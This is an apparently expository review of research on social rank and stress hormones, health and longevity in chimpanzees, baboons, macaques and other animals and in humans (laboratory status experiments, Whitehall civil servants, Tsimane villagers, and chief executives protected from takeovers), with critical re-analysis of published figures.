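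### Ngogo: no link with cortisol, but more worms

The Ngogo community, also in Kibale National Park, was much larger, with about 150 chimpanzees, including 24 adult males, at the time of the research. In *The costs of dominance*, Muehlenbein and Watts (2010) analysed 67 droppings from 22 of these males over three months in 2002. High-ranking males displayed far more often than low-ranking ones, but their cortisol was no higher.

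Muller and colleagues consider this study hard to interpret because it had only one to five samples per male, did not report whether fertile females were present, and took place in a stable period. The small number of samples is a serious weakness, since a few unusual readings could hide a difference between ranks. The stable period is a weaker objection, because glucocorticoids also rose with rank during stable periods at Kanyawara.

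The Ngogo data showed that high-ranking males had more testosterone, so they could detect at least a strong relationship. Ngogo also poses a problem for the argument about the number of males at Taï. If more rivals make high rank more stressful, the effect should have been easiest to find at Ngogo, which had more than twice as many adult males as Kanyawara.

Muehlenbein and Watts suggest that social support may have protected the high-ranking males, who received more grooming than others and more often had partners in fights. If so, whether high rank is stressful may depend on how many reliable allies a male has, as well as how many rivals.

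High-ranking males at Ngogo also carried more species of parasitic worm, which may be another cost of rank. Muehlenbein and Watts propose that testosterone weakened the males' defences against worms, and that costs like this may limit how long a male stays alpha. But high-ranking males may instead have been more exposed to worms, for example by mating more often. The researchers counted worm species rather than individual worms, so a male with more species was not necessarily sicker.

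### Illness and ageing

The clearest link between high rank and illness comes from Kanyawara, where respiratory disease contributed to 27 percent of deaths over 31 years. Emery Thompson, Machanda and colleagues (2018), in *Risk factors for respiratory illness in a community of wild chimpanzees*, analysed 22 years of health records for signs such as a wet cough or a runny nose. Among adult males, the effect of rank depended on age:

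effect of rank on the log odds of illness = −2.734 + 0.082 × age

At age 20, an alpha male chimpanzee's odds of showing signs of illness in a given month were about a third of the lowest-ranking male's (log odds ratio −1.09). The difference disappeared at about age 33, and by 45 the alpha's odds were about 2.6 times the lowest-ranking male's (log odds ratio 0.96). Rank made no difference to females' risk.

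Competing for rank may become harder on the body with age, so that an older male cannot display all day and still fight off an infection as a strong young male can. The young, low-ranking males who often fell ill may have been under similar strain, since they were growing quickly and entering the adult hierarchy. But illness may also keep young males from rising in rank.

The pattern may not hold elsewhere. An eight-year study at Gombe found no effect of rank on respiratory signs, although no major outbreak occurred in that time. The Kanyawara result also concerns signs of illness, not deaths. An outbreak in 2013 killed the alpha male, but also four other chimpanzees, including an infant and the oldest member of the community.

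Injuries follow a different pattern from respiratory illness. Lonsdorf and colleagues found that a male's risk of injury rose until his mid-30s and then fell, while a female's stayed fairly steady. They attribute the peak to competition for rank and mates, because males usually have their highest status around that age. However, they did not compare males of different ranks, and males also risk injury when they hunt and patrol.

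It is still uncertain whether years of high glucocorticoids damage a male's health. In *Minimal Evidence of Inflammaging in Naturalistic Chimpanzee Populations*, Cole, Emery Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether markers of inflammation and cell damage rose with age in 50 wild chimpanzees at Kanyawara. Only one marker did, and the rise was modest. They did not test the effect of rank, so harm to a few males that were dominant for years could be hidden in the average.

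Glucocorticoids rise with age, by about 17 percent over 20 years, even though older males fight less. Because this rise adds to the stress of competition, Muller and colleagues suspect that glucocorticoids limit how long a male can stay at the top. If they are right, males with the highest glucocorticoids for their age and rank should be the next to lose their positions.

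## Female primates: when high rank is the less stressful place

Female baboons and macaques mostly inherit their rank, so they seldom need to fight for it, whereas a male chimpanzee has to keep displaying to stay at the top. Like a female baboon, a female rhesus macaque typically ranks just below her mother, as Cunliffe (2016) describes in *The epigenetic impacts of social stress*.

Among baboons, a younger sister usually outranks her older sisters. If the second-ranking female has two daughters, the elder matures first and takes third place. When the younger matures, she takes third place and her sister drops to fourth. Every female below them also drops a place without having lost a fight. Females with no living mother or sisters tend to rank lower.

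Other baboons interrupt a high-ranking female's feeding less, attack her less and groom her more. High-ranking mothers also resume menstrual cycles sooner after giving birth, perhaps because they recover their energy faster, according to *Insights into the evolution of social systems and species from baboon studies*. A female with these advantages and without the fighting and mate guarding that burden males should have lower glucocorticoids than lower-ranking females.

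### Amboseli: the alpha female stands apart

Levy (2022), in *How the Outside Gets in*, tested this prediction at Amboseli, in work first published in 2020. The study used 14,172 droppings collected over 18 years from 237 adult females in 15 groups. Levy built a statistical model of glucocorticoid levels that accounted for age, pregnancy, season, group size and how long each sample had been stored, then added five measures of rank, mostly one at a time, to see which improved the model.

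The test was the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that combines a model's fit to the data with a penalty for each extra term. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually ignore differences of less than 2.

| Measure of rank added | Change in AIC |
|---|---|
| Alpha or not | −8.7 |
| Proportional rank | −1.4 |
| Elo rating | +0.5 |
| Ordinal rank | +1.3 |
| High, middle or low | +2.8 |

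Only alpha status clearly improved the model. By a standard conversion, e^(8.7/2), the model with alpha status was about 77 times better supported than the model without rank. A researcher who had used only ordinal rank would have concluded that rank made no difference to females' glucocorticoids. Sorting females into high, middle and low ranks also hid the effect. In a group of 18, about the average size, the alpha would share the "high" category with five other females.

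Levy reports that alpha females had glucocorticoid levels 8.2 percent lower than other females. The published table instead puts the other females 8.2 percent above the alphas (95 percent interval 3.2 to 13.4 percent), which makes the alphas 7.6 percent lower. Once the model included alpha status, the rest of the rank order hardly mattered. Apart from the alpha effect, the lowest-ranking female had levels an estimated 1.9 percent higher than the highest-ranking one, and the true difference could easily be zero.

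An 8 percent difference is about the same as the effect of seven years of ageing. The dry season raised females' glucocorticoids by 10 percent, and pregnancy raised them by 22 percent.

Alpha males at Amboseli differ from other males in the opposite direction. Levy converts Gesquiere's 2011 estimate for them to an increase of 10.7 percent, which implies that Gesquiere used base-10 logarithms. Levy also suggests that rank has a smaller effect on females because they inherit it. The figures are weak evidence of a smaller effect, since the interval for females includes a 10.7 percent difference.

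It is unclear why only the alpha female benefits. Levy first suggests that her rank is more secure. Most females fall below their grown daughters in rank as they age, but alphas rarely do, and changes in rank have been associated with higher glucocorticoids in female chacma baboons. Levy also suggests that a female may receive most of her aggression from those ranked just above her. If so, every female except the alpha is exposed to this aggression, which would explain why the second-ranking female is little better off than the lowest-ranking.

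Of six earlier studies of female baboons, two found higher glucocorticoids in low-ranking females and four found no significant effect of rank. To check whether small samples could explain this, Levy drew thousands of random subsets from the Amboseli data. When the subsets matched the size of one earlier study, with 532 samples from 22 females, proportional rank had a significant effect in only 9.6 percent of them. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent. A study of that size would therefore usually fail to detect the effect, even if it were real.

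Some of the disagreement between studies may also come from how researchers handle repeated samples. Levy had an average of 60 samples per female, and samples from the same female tend to resemble each other. When Levy left out the statistical term that accounts for this, ordinal rank appeared to have an effect.

Although the Amboseli study had 14,172 samples, only 19 of its females were ever alpha. Because females usually keep the rank they inherit, researchers have few chances to compare the same female at different ranks, as Gesquiere did with males. An alpha female probably also had a high-ranking mother, and the young of high-ranking mothers grow faster, so her low glucocorticoids could come from a good start in life rather than from her rank.

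### Experiments that assign rank

Snyder-Mackler and colleagues (2016) got around this problem by manipulating rank. They formed nine groups of five captive female rhesus macaques, adding the females one at a time, and those added earlier usually ranked higher. After about a year, the researchers put females who had held the same or neighbouring ranks together in new groups, again one at a time. In Scientific American's *Who's Top Monkey?*, Jenny Tung, one of the researchers, compared this to putting CEOs together, since some would stay at the top and others would fall to the bottom. A female's rank in the first year had almost no correlation with her rank in the second (0.06).

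The researchers sorted white blood cells into five types and measured which genes were active in each. Rank had the largest effect in natural killer cells, which destroy infected cells, where it affected the activity of 1,676 genes. It affected 284 genes in helper T cells, which coordinate the immune response, fewer than 100 in each of two other types, and none in monocytes. Genes that promote inflammation were more active in the natural killer cells of low-ranking females.

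These differences largely followed the females' new ranks. About 80 percent of the rank-sensitive genes in natural killer cells responded to rank in the same direction in both years, even though the females had changed ranks. An earlier experiment with assigned ranks, which Cunliffe describes, had linked 987 genes to rank.

In the wild, a sickly female might both rank low and have an unusual immune system, so a correlation between the two would not show that low rank caused the immune difference. In the experiment, the researchers decided which females entered first, regardless of their health. Snyder-Mackler told Henry, in *Low Social Status May Weaken Immune System in Monkeys*, that there was "nothing intrinsic about these females" that gave them low or high status. The researchers also regrouped the females and observed them at different ranks, so fixed traits such as genes or a hard early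 life cannot easily explain the results. Neither can differences in access to food or medical care.

However, the researchers did not control rank completely. The correlation between order of entry and rank was −0.57 in the first year and −0.68 in the second, so order of entry explained about a third of the variation in rank and then just under half. A female's temperament or strength could have influenced the rest. The causal claim is still much stronger than any from field studies, but it depends on the regrouping as well as on the order of entry.

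It is less certain which part of low rank does the harm. Low-ranking females received more harassment and took part in less grooming. Among the rank-sensitive genes in natural killer cells, grooming statistically accounted for part of rank's effect in 33 percent, and harassment in 8 percent. In helper T cells, the two were about equally important. A lack of friendly contact may therefore matter at least as much as being bullied. But the researchers manipulated only rank, so the comparison between grooming and harassment is correlational.

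### Inflammation and vaccines

In the second year, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues also simulated infection by exposing the females' blood samples for four hours to lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the outer wall of some bacteria. Immune cells detect it with a receptor that can set off two chains of signals. One leads mainly to inflammation, which helps fight bacteria, and the other mainly to defences against viruses. Low-ranking females' cells responded more strongly overall and more through the inflammatory chain, while high-ranking females' cells responded more through the antiviral one.

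These results do not quite support Henry's claim that immune systems performed more poorly at lower ranks. A strong response to bacteria could help a female who is often bitten, but it could harm her if it continues for years, since long-term inflammation contributes to heart disease and other illnesses. The researchers also ran this test only in the second year, so they could not check whether a female's response changed with her rank.

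A vaccine trial provides better evidence that low rank weakens protection. Barroso-Batista, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure*, assigned ranks to 47 female rhesus macaques in ten groups and gave them a flu vaccine. None had been exposed to the virus before. After 28 days, antibodies had risen about 1.5 times as much in the top quarter of females as in the bottom quarter. A second test, of how well the antibodies blocked the virus, also favored higher-ranking females, but the difference was not statistically significant.

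About a year later, the researchers rearranged the groups and gave a booster. A female's rank at her first vaccination still predicted her response (p = 0.008). Her current rank did not clearly predict it (p = 0.1), but the difference between the two p-values is too small to rule out an effect. Low rank during a first infection may therefore have lasting effects, even though much of the gene activity in the 2016 experiment changed with rank. This experiment also controlled rank less tightly than the earlier one, because order of entry explained only about a quarter of the variation in rank in the first groups and less in the second.

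Glucocorticoids may explain only a small part of these immune effects. Snyder-Mackler and colleagues gave the females dexamethasone, a synthetic glucocorticoid, to test how sensitive their stress response was to it. This sensitivity helped explain the effect of rank in only 155 of the 3,494 genes whose expression differed by rank after exposure to lipopolysaccharide.

Cortisol results also differ between studies of captive females. Cunliffe describes constructed groups in which harassment left subordinates with chronically high cortisol. But *Effects of Lifelong Low Social Status on Inflammatory Markers*, which followed 27 female rhesus macaques from infancy to adulthood, reports no effect of rank on resting cortisol. A constructed group consists of unrelated strangers, so a low-ranking female has no mother or sisters to turn to. She may find her position harder than a female who grew up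 with low rank. The experiments show that rank can alter immunity, but if so, they may overstate the effect in family groups.

### Lactating chimpanzees

How stressful low rank is for a female can depend on the group she is in. In *Rank effects on social stress in lactating chimpanzees*, Markham, Santymire and colleagues (2014) compared glucocorticoid levels in mothers' droppings with daily records of behaviour at Gombe over 37 months. Rank had no overall effect on these levels. But low-ranking mothers had higher levels in larger parties and in parties with more males per female, while high-ranking mothers showed no comparable change.

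Males directed more aggression at low-ranking mothers than at high-ranking ones, so social threat is a likely cause. Markham and colleagues also found that diet quality did not change significantly with party size. This counts against food as the explanation but does not rule it out, because a mother in a large party could eat the same foods but get less of them. C-peptide or T3 measurements would help settle this.

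Splitting into parties affects the sexes differently. A high-ranking male probably has to display again each time parties meet, while a low-ranking mother can avoid trouble by staying in a small party. She may then miss good feeding trees or company for her infant. In that case low rank limits what she does, even if her average glucocorticoid level looks normal.

### Females who do pay for high rank

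Female ring-tailed lemurs win and keep their ranks through aggression rather than inheriting them, and their top-ranking females have high glucocorticoids, much as high-ranking male chimpanzees do. This suggests that fighting for rank affects glucocorticoid levels more than being male does.

Inherited ranks can also become contested. *Matrilineal Behavioral and Physiological Changes following the Removal of a Non-Alpha Matriarch* describes a rhesus macaque family that lost its senior female. Aggression increased, relatives changed ranks, and those that rose most had the largest increases in hair cortisol. This was a single family, but the result fits the idea that rising through conflict is stressful for females too.

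High rank can be stressful for a different reason in cooperative breeders, species in which some group members help raise others' young. Scott Creel and colleagues found higher glucocorticoids in dominant African wild dogs of both sexes and in dominant female dwarf mongooses. Biologists had previously suspected the opposite pattern, with dominant females keeping subordinates stressed to stop them from breeding. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Social correlates of the dominance rank and long-term cortisol levels*, list similar results for female marmosets and for cotton-top tamarins of both sexes.

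In the species Creel studied, dominant animals do nearly all the breeding, so part of the difference may come from reproduction. Pregnancy raised glucocorticoids by 22 percent in the Amboseli baboons. If it did the same in a cooperative breeder, a dominant female who was pregnant for a third of the year would average about 7 percent more than a subordinate who never bred. Pregnancy cannot explain the high levels in dominant male wild dogs, however, so defending a breeding position probably raises glucocorticoids too.

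Banded mongooses are a useful comparison because several females in a group breed at the same time. In *Elevated glucocorticoid concentrations during gestation predict reduced reproductive success*, Sanderson, Nichols and colleagues (2015) found no difference in glucocorticoids between ranks before pregnancy. This fits the idea that dominant females are under the most physiological strain where they do most of the breeding.

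Wolves show that living conditions matter too. In three wild packs in Yellowstone, alpha females had higher glucocorticoid levels than subordinate females. In a captive pack in Nova Scotia, however, the lowest-ranking female had the highest levels, possibly because she could not leave the pack.

### How much the route to rank explains

Sapolsky predicted that dominant animals would be more stressed than subordinates where they keep their rank through frequent fights. Subordinates should be more stressed where dominant animals rely on intimidation, especially if the subordinates have little social support. The prediction broadly fits Jacinta Beehner and Thore Bergman's 2017 survey of wild primates, in which high rank usually went with lower glucocorticoid levels in females but higher levels in males.

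The survey cannot show that the route to rank is the cause, because male baboons fight for rank and females inherit it, so any other difference between the sexes could produce the same pattern. The lemurs are more informative because they are females who fight. Male rhesus macaques are also informative because they mostly rise by waiting their turn rather than fighting. Milich and colleagues still found that alphas had higher glucocorticoids than the next two males during the mating season. What a male does at the top can apparently raise his glucocorticoids even if he got there peacefully.

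Cavigelli and Caruso's idea that dominant animals have acute stress and subordinates have chronic stress could explain the findings in both baboons and lemurs. A female baboon who inherits her rank has few contests and so few hormone peaks, so subordinates have the higher average hormone level. A dominant lemur who has to fight could have enough peaks to raise her average above that of subordinates.

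In a 2018 survey across vertebrates, Bobby Habig and colleagues found that dominant males generally had more parasites. This difference may also depend on more than how males gain their rank, which would matter less if they pick up parasites mainly by mating and eating more.

Strict hierarchies do not always make subordinates more stressed, either. Feng and colleagues found higher cortisol in subordinates among 11 captive adult male rhesus macaques, but not among 13 adolescents, whose hierarchies were looser, and concluded that strict hierarchies are harder on subordinates. Yet the same team had earlier found that low rank in captive females was associated with high cortisol only in the looser groups.

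How females acquire rank therefore explains well why high-ranking female baboons and macaques avoid the strain that high rank puts on males, but it explains less well how much low rank harms females. The second-ranking female at Amboseli inherited her rank as peacefully as the alpha did, yet her glucocorticoids were about as high as those of the lowest-ranking females.

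## People given or holding status in laboratories, workplaces and villages

Researchers can assign rank to people as well as to captive macaques, though only for an hour or two. Erik Knight and Pranjal Mehta did this to test whether high rank protects against stress only while the hierarchy is stable, an idea from Sapolsky's work on olive baboons. Knight (2017) describes the experiment in *Psychosocial and Endocrine Antecedents of Responses to Social-Evaluative Stress*.

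### Managers and builders

The participants were 118 students with an average age of about 20, slightly more than half of them women. The researchers told each student that they would solve a puzzle with a partner, one as manager and the other as builder. The manager would direct the work, then evaluate the builder to decide how to split a $10 bonus. The researchers said they had chosen the roles according to "leadership skills and experience", but they assigned them at random. The partner was working for the researchers, and there was no puzzle.

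Each student first took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory stressor that resembles a job interview. After five minutes of preparation, the student spent five minutes explaining why they were qualified for their ideal job and another five doing repeated subtraction aloud. Two evaluators watched with neutral expressions.

To make the roles stable or unstable, the researchers told half the students that their performance in the interview would not affect their role, and the other half that their role could change depending on how they did.

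The students gave saliva samples before the interview and 0, 20 and 40 minutes after it. The published averages are in natural logarithms, which convert to these percentage changes from the first sample:

| Role | Cortisol just after | Cortisol 40 minutes later | Testosterone just after | Interview score (1 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, stable | +11% | −17% | +7% | 5.40 |
| Builder, stable | +27% | +12% | +15% | 4.72 |
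| Manager, unstable | +52% | +34% | +22% | 5.26 |
| Builder, unstable | +26% | +5% | +12% | 5.23 |

Cortisol differed most clearly between the two groups of managers, rising far more in those who could lose their position than in those who could not. The stability of the hierarchy accounted for about 14 percent of the variation among managers (p = 0.005) but made almost no difference to builders. This suggests that the threat of losing status mattered, and not just the importance of the interview, because builders in the unstable hierarchy also had something to gain by performing well.

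The effect of status on both hormones depended on stability. This interaction accounted for 4.4 percent of the variation in the immediate cortisol response (p = 0.030) and 6.6 percent for testosterone (p = 0.008). Men and women showed similar patterns.

Whether instability made managers more stressed than builders is less certain. In their review *Neuroendocrine and Cardiovascular Responses to Shifting Status*, Scheepers and Knight say that it did, as measured by both testosterone and cortisol. The difference in testosterone was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the published averages for cortisol imply a difference of 0.19 in the logarithm, with a standard error of about 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. As with the olive baboons, instability clearly removed the advantage of high rank but may not have reversed it. In the stable hierarchy, managers had significantly lower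 cortisol than builders only in the last sample, 40 minutes after the interview.

Three assistants scored the interviews from videos of the speeches, without knowing anyone's role. Managers outperformed builders in the stable hierarchy but not in the unstable one, mainly because builders did better when they had a chance of promotion. Managers at risk of demotion performed about as well as secure managers, despite having higher cortisol.

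Secure managers also felt more in control than any other group. Students who felt more in control tended to perform better, and those whose testosterone rose more tended to perform worse. Changes in cortisol explained none of the differences in performance.

Knight acknowledges that a single rise in cortisol does no harm, so the response seen in the experiment could damage health only if the threat to status kept recurring. The manager's role also combined respect for supposed skill with power over money, so the experiment can't show which of the two the students feared losing.

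### Has anyone repeated it?

There seems to be no direct replication of the hormone results as of late 2026. The closest experiments measured the heart and blood vessels. When a person tackles a demanding task, the heart works harder. In what psychologists call a challenge response, the blood vessels relax and the heart pumps more blood, while in a threat response the vessels tighten and the heart's output stays about the same.

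Scheepers and Knight describe a similarly designed experiment by Scheepers and colleagues, in which low-status people showed the threat response when status was stable and high-status people showed it when status was unstable. Scheepers and colleagues found the same pattern with groups that had no prior meaning. They sorted people into categories such as "holistic perceivers" and "detailed perceivers", told them which group had done better on a test, and said the result was either a good or a poor guide to the next test. Members of the better group showed the threat response when they heard their lead might not last.

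These results make Knight and Mehta's conclusion more believable, but evidence from experiments on status in general is weaker. Petrova (2025), in *Your social status has a surprising influence on your biological stress responses*, reports a meta-analysis of 25 experiments with 2,005 people. On average, giving people low status had almost no effect on their heart rate, blood pressure or cortisol. Low status did increase cardiovascular responses in the seven experiments that based it on cues such as family income or clothing, but not in those that based it on task performance.

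Knight and Mehta's results would predict an average near zero if the 25 experiments included both secure and insecure positions. One would also expect an average near zero if an hour-long role is too trivial to affect most people.

Status that people already hold can have the opposite effect from status in the stable laboratory hierarchy. The review *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* describes a study of students living in a dormitory. Those who rated their own status as high had the usual rise in cortisol during the mock interview, while those who rated it as low had a weak response. Among army recruits in basic training, the men their peers ranked highest also had the strongest response. Their hierarchy may still have been unsettled, since new recruits have known each other for only a few weeks. Or high-status people may care more about making a good impression.

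Evidence from workplaces is more limited. One study found that high-ranking managers, especially those with dominant personalities, reported more stress when their hierarchy was unstable. Scheepers and Knight knew of no study that had measured how perceived instability affects hormones or the cardiovascular system in a real workplace.

### Leaders and their sense of control

Leaders in secure jobs seem to have less cortisol than other people. In *Leadership is associated with lower levels of stress*, Sherman, Lee and colleagues (2012) recruited military officers and government officials from an executive course at Harvard, along with Boston residents of similar age, sex and ethnicity. They counted anyone who managed others as a leader. Each person gave one saliva sample at about 3:30 p.m., and 148 leaders and 65 non-leaders provided usable samples.

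The average leader's cortisol level was 0.54 standard deviations below the average non-leader's. If cortisol levels follow a bell curve, about 70 percent of the leaders had less cortisol than the average non-leader. Leaders also reported less anxiety. Both differences remained after Sherman and colleagues accounted for age, sex, education, income and mood.

Leaders typically woke at 6:00 and non-leaders at 7:30, so the leaders' cortisol had an extra hour and a half to fall by mid-afternoon. But the difference in cortisol remained significant when Sherman and colleagues accounted for waking time.

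A second study compared leaders with one another. Among the 75 who gave usable samples, those with more subordinates and more authority had lower cortisol (standardized coefficient of −0.36) and less anxiety (−0.23). Sherman and colleagues proposed that a sense of control explained both results. They measured it with statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say."

The published coefficients show how much of each relationship the sense of control can explain. A leader whose rank was one standard deviation higher scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on control. Each standard deviation of control went with 0.61 less anxiety and 0.20 less cortisol:

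- anxiety: 0.36 × 0.61 = 0.22, out of a total of 0.23
- cortisol: 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.07, out of a total of 0.36

A sense of control accounts for nearly all of the relationship between rank and anxiety, but only about a fifth of the one between rank and cortisol. The questions used to measure sense of control come close to asking people whether they have power, so senior leaders' high scores are unsurprising.

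Having more subordinates in total was associated with a greater sense of control, but managing more people directly was not. Sherman and colleagues suggest that senior leaders can delegate daily management. Male chimpanzees, by contrast, have to perform their displays themselves.

Calm people may also be more likely to become leaders, as Sherman and colleagues acknowledge. This kind of selection made a 1958 experiment on rhesus monkeys misleading. Critics later found that the researchers had given the more emotionally reactive monkeys control over whether they received electric shocks, instead of assigning control at random. Those monkeys developed more ulcers than the monkeys without control, which had seemed to show that responsibility was bad for health.

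*The Interaction of Testosterone and Cortisol Is Associated with Attained Status* (Sherman, Lerner and colleagues, 2015), a later study of male executives, treated hormones as a possible cause of success. Men with more testosterone had more subordinates, but only if their cortisol was low. The researchers suggest that testosterone encourages men to seek status and that cortisol blocks this effect. Cortisol alone did not predict how many subordinates a man had once testosterone and age were taken into account, so the earlier relationship between rank and cortisol may be less general than it looked.

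Both studies measured people at only one stage of their careers. Measuring the same people before and after a promotion, as Gesquiere did with baboons at different ranks, would help show whether leadership lowers cortisol or people with low cortisol become leaders.

The 2012 results also provide little evidence about instability. Sherman and colleagues found that how long a person had held a job made no difference, but most of the leaders came from organisations committed to promoting them. An organisation in turmoil would be unlikely to send its staff on the kind of course these leaders attended.

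Most of these leaders also had superiors, since the course recruited officers at about the level of colonel and civil servants of equivalent rank. They are more like the high-ranking Amboseli males below the alpha, who also had low glucocorticoids in the 2011 study, than like the alpha himself.

### British civil servants

The Whitehall studies of British civil servants are best known for showing that health worsens with each step down in employment grade. Nearly all the participants had office jobs, so the difference between office work and dangerous manual work does not fully explain the gradient.

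In *Retirement and Socioeconomic Differences in Diurnal Cortisol* (2017), Chandola, Rouxel and colleagues looked for a similar gradient in cortisol. They used saliva samples from 1,143 participants in the second study, Whitehall II, which began with 10,308 civil servants in the 1980s. Cortisol falls from morning to bedtime, and long-term stress can flatten this daily slope. In earlier work on the same cohort, people whose bedtime cortisol was one standard deviation higher had about twice the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within six to eight years.

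In samples from 2007 to 2009, average bedtime cortisol was 17 percent of the waking level in the highest grades, 23 percent in the middle grades and 28 percent in the lowest. Cortisol therefore fell proportionally least over the day in the lowest grades, but those grades included only 67 people. The pattern was also much weaker in samples from the same people five years earlier, when the figures were 16, 14 and 19 percent.

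People in the highest grades had slightly more cortisol on waking than those in the lowest grades, but less at bedtime, so a researcher who took only waking samples could conclude that high rank was more stressful. *Socioeconomic status and central adiposity as determinants of stress-related biological responses*, however, reports more cortisol across the day in people of lower socioeconomic status, but no difference in how steeply it fell.

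Chandola and colleagues expected retirement to narrow the difference between grades, because the lowest grades usually have the most stressful working conditions. Retired people did have steeper cortisol slopes than those still working, but retirees from the lowest grades still had flatter slopes than those from the highest. Retirees no longer had superiors at work, so the remaining difference must come from something else, such as lower income or lasting effects of earlier stress.

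### Influence without authority among the Tsimane

Researchers can test the effects of status where formal power is very limited by studying the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia. The Tsimane farm, fish and hunt, and live in villages of 30 to 700 people. They settle disputes and plan shared work at meetings, where no man can give another orders, and they criticise anyone who is aggressive or authoritarian. Even the elected village head has to lead by consensus. A Tsimane man who made displays like a chimpanzee's would probably lose influence.

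von Rueden, Trumble and colleagues (2014), in *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers*, measured the influence of 199 men in four villages. They randomly chose half the men in each village as raters and showed them photographs of the others. Each rater, in private, ranked the men by "whose voice carries the most weight during community debates." In the two larger villages, nine raters each placed a man in a set of nine photographs, so his total could range from 9 to 81. Men who scored higher also spoke more at meetings (a correlation of 0.53), which suggests that the rankings measured something real.

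Von Rueden and colleagues had full background data for 103 of the men, along with cortisol measurements from their first urine of the morning. More influential men had lower cortisol, and the relationship became stronger after the researchers accounted for age, body mass and income. The most influential quarter of men had levels 0.51 standard deviations below those of the least influential quarter. This is close to the difference between leaders and non-leaders in the Harvard study, although the Tsimane figure compares only the top and bottom quarters.

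Income had the opposite effect. Influential men earned more, but among equally influential men, those who earned more had higher cortisol. Wage work may lead men to compare themselves with richer people in town, or cause quarrels at home over how to spend the money.

Von Rueden and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect of influence:

- **Support.** Influential men had more partners who shared food and work with them, and men with more partners had lower cortisol. Accounting for this reduced the effect of influence by a third.
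- **Conflict.** Influential men were involved in more disputes with other men, not fewer, and men in more disputes did not have higher cortisol.
- **Personality.** None of the traits measured explained the relationship or significantly changed its strength.

The result on support resembles the finding that a lack of grooming seemed to matter at least as much as harassment in female macaques. Support also has practical value. After crops failed in one village, only men in the top quarter for influence reported that non-relatives had helped their families. As von Rueden and colleagues acknowledge, men with little influence may therefore have had more cortisol because they were short of food, and not only because they felt insecure.

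The study provides little evidence about stability because the hierarchies barely changed. In the one village where the researchers measured influence twice, the 2005 and 2009 rankings had a correlation of 0.84. Changes in influence did not predict cortisol in that village as a whole. But among the 19 men who lost influence and had cortisol data, those who lost more had higher cortisol at the end of the period.

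This result fits the idea that losing status is stressful, but it comes from a small subgroup, and illness could also explain it. Men who lost more influence were also more likely to have respiratory infections. Frequent illness may raise a man's cortisol and also cause him to speak less at meetings and lose influence.

The researchers also used the number of disputes per man as a rough measure of instability across the four villages. The effect of influence was no different in villages with more disputes. But a village can have many disputes without anyone's influence changing, so this was a weak test.

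Influential men had fewer respiratory infections, with the odds of one 27 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in influence. They did not have fewer skin infections, gut parasites or heart problems.

The review *Minimally invasive biomarkers in human and non‐human primate evolutionary biology* lists a relationship between status and cortisol similar to that in the Tsimane among villagers in Dominica and Papua New Guinea, but none among women in a fairly egalitarian group of hunter-gatherers in Tanzania.

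### Why human leaders are hard to compare with alpha males

The results from workplaces and villages fit the stress of subordination hypothesis better than the results from male baboons and chimpanzees do. One reason may be that human leaders seldom do the things that make high rank so demanding for those males. For example, colonels and influential Tsimane men do not have to follow a partner around all day to keep rivals away.

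People also belong to several hierarchies at once. An alpha baboon's troop is almost his entire social world, and his rank there affects his access to food and mates. A clerk may take orders all day and captain a football team in the evening. People tend to value most the hierarchy in which they rank highest, according to *Status, Stress and Performance in Track and Field Athletes*. If the clerk cares more about football than work, his employment grade is a poor guide to how much status he feels he has.

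A study of Scottish schools shows how much the choice of hierarchy matters. West, Sweeting and colleagues (2010), in *The relative importance of family socioeconomic status and school-based peer hierarchies*, asked 15-year-olds to place themselves on seven ladders, including popularity, grades and sport. The answers formed three largely separate hierarchies. The researchers then compared them with morning cortisol in 2,824 pupils:

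| Hierarchy | Boys with higher cortisol | Girls with higher cortisol |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork and behaviour | No clear pattern | Those lower down |
| Popularity among peers | Those higher up | Only those at the top |
| Sport | Those at the bottom | All except those at the top |

Among girls, high rank in popularity and low rank in grades were both associated with higher cortisol. Family background, measured by parents' occupation, neighbourhood deprivation and signs of affluence such as cars, computers and holidays, had little or no relationship with cortisol.

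West and colleagues suggest that high popularity is stressful because it is easily lost, whereas academic standing is more stable. This fits Knight and Mehta's results, but West and colleagues assumed the difference in stability rather than measuring it. The pupils also ranked themselves, so stress may have affected which rung they chose.

Income also complicates the comparison. The leaders in the Harvard study typically had family incomes of $100,000 to $150,000, compared with $50,000 to $75,000 for the non-leaders. Money can pay for better housing, medical care and help at home, which may reduce stress whether or not a person has authority. Statistical adjustment for income removes only part of this difference, because people in the same income band can have very different savings and debts. An alpha baboon gets first access to food but, unlike a person with savings, cannot store it for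 the days when he is guarding a female.

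## Chief executives and heads of government: does the top job shorten life?

Most of the leaders with low cortisol in the Harvard study had superiors. Chief executives and heads of government are more like alpha males, because they hold the top position and rivals can remove them from it. The main studies of such people did not measure hormones, but they include exact dates of death for hundreds of people, which the baboon researchers lack.

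### Protection from takeovers

In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes, and the chief executive often loses the job. Borgschulte, Guenzel and colleagues (2025), in *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death*, tested whether chief executives live longer when American laws protect their companies from such takeovers.

Between 1985 and 1997, 33 states passed business combination laws. These stopped a large shareholder from carrying out certain transactions with a company, usually for three to five years, which made hostile takeovers harder.

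The laws work as a natural experiment because they covered a company based on where it was incorporated (legally registered), which was often not where it operated. Two chief executives could run similar companies in the same city in 1989, and only one might be protected. Borgschulte and colleagues could therefore account for local conditions such as pollution and the state of the economy. Few companies had lobbied for the laws, so most chief executives had played no part in securing their own protection.

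The main analysis covered 1,605 heads of large US companies, all appointed before the laws passed. This avoided a problem with later appointments, since less resilient people might have sought the job once it became easier. The researchers traced deaths up to October 2017 and estimated how protection and age affected the logarithm of the risk of death:

- protection by a law: −0.217
- each extra year of age: +0.112

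Protected chief executives therefore had about a 20 percent lower risk of death (e^−0.217 = 0.80), roughly the same reduction as being two years younger (0.217 / 0.112 = 1.9).

Borgschulte and colleagues describe this as two more years of life, but the gain is probably somewhat smaller. A protected 57-year-old has the same risk of death as an unprotected 55-year-old. Remaining life expectancy at 55 is less than two years longer than at 57, because some people die in between. If 2.4 percent die between 55 and 57, and each loses about 25 years, the gain is 2 − (0.024 × 25) = 1.4 years.

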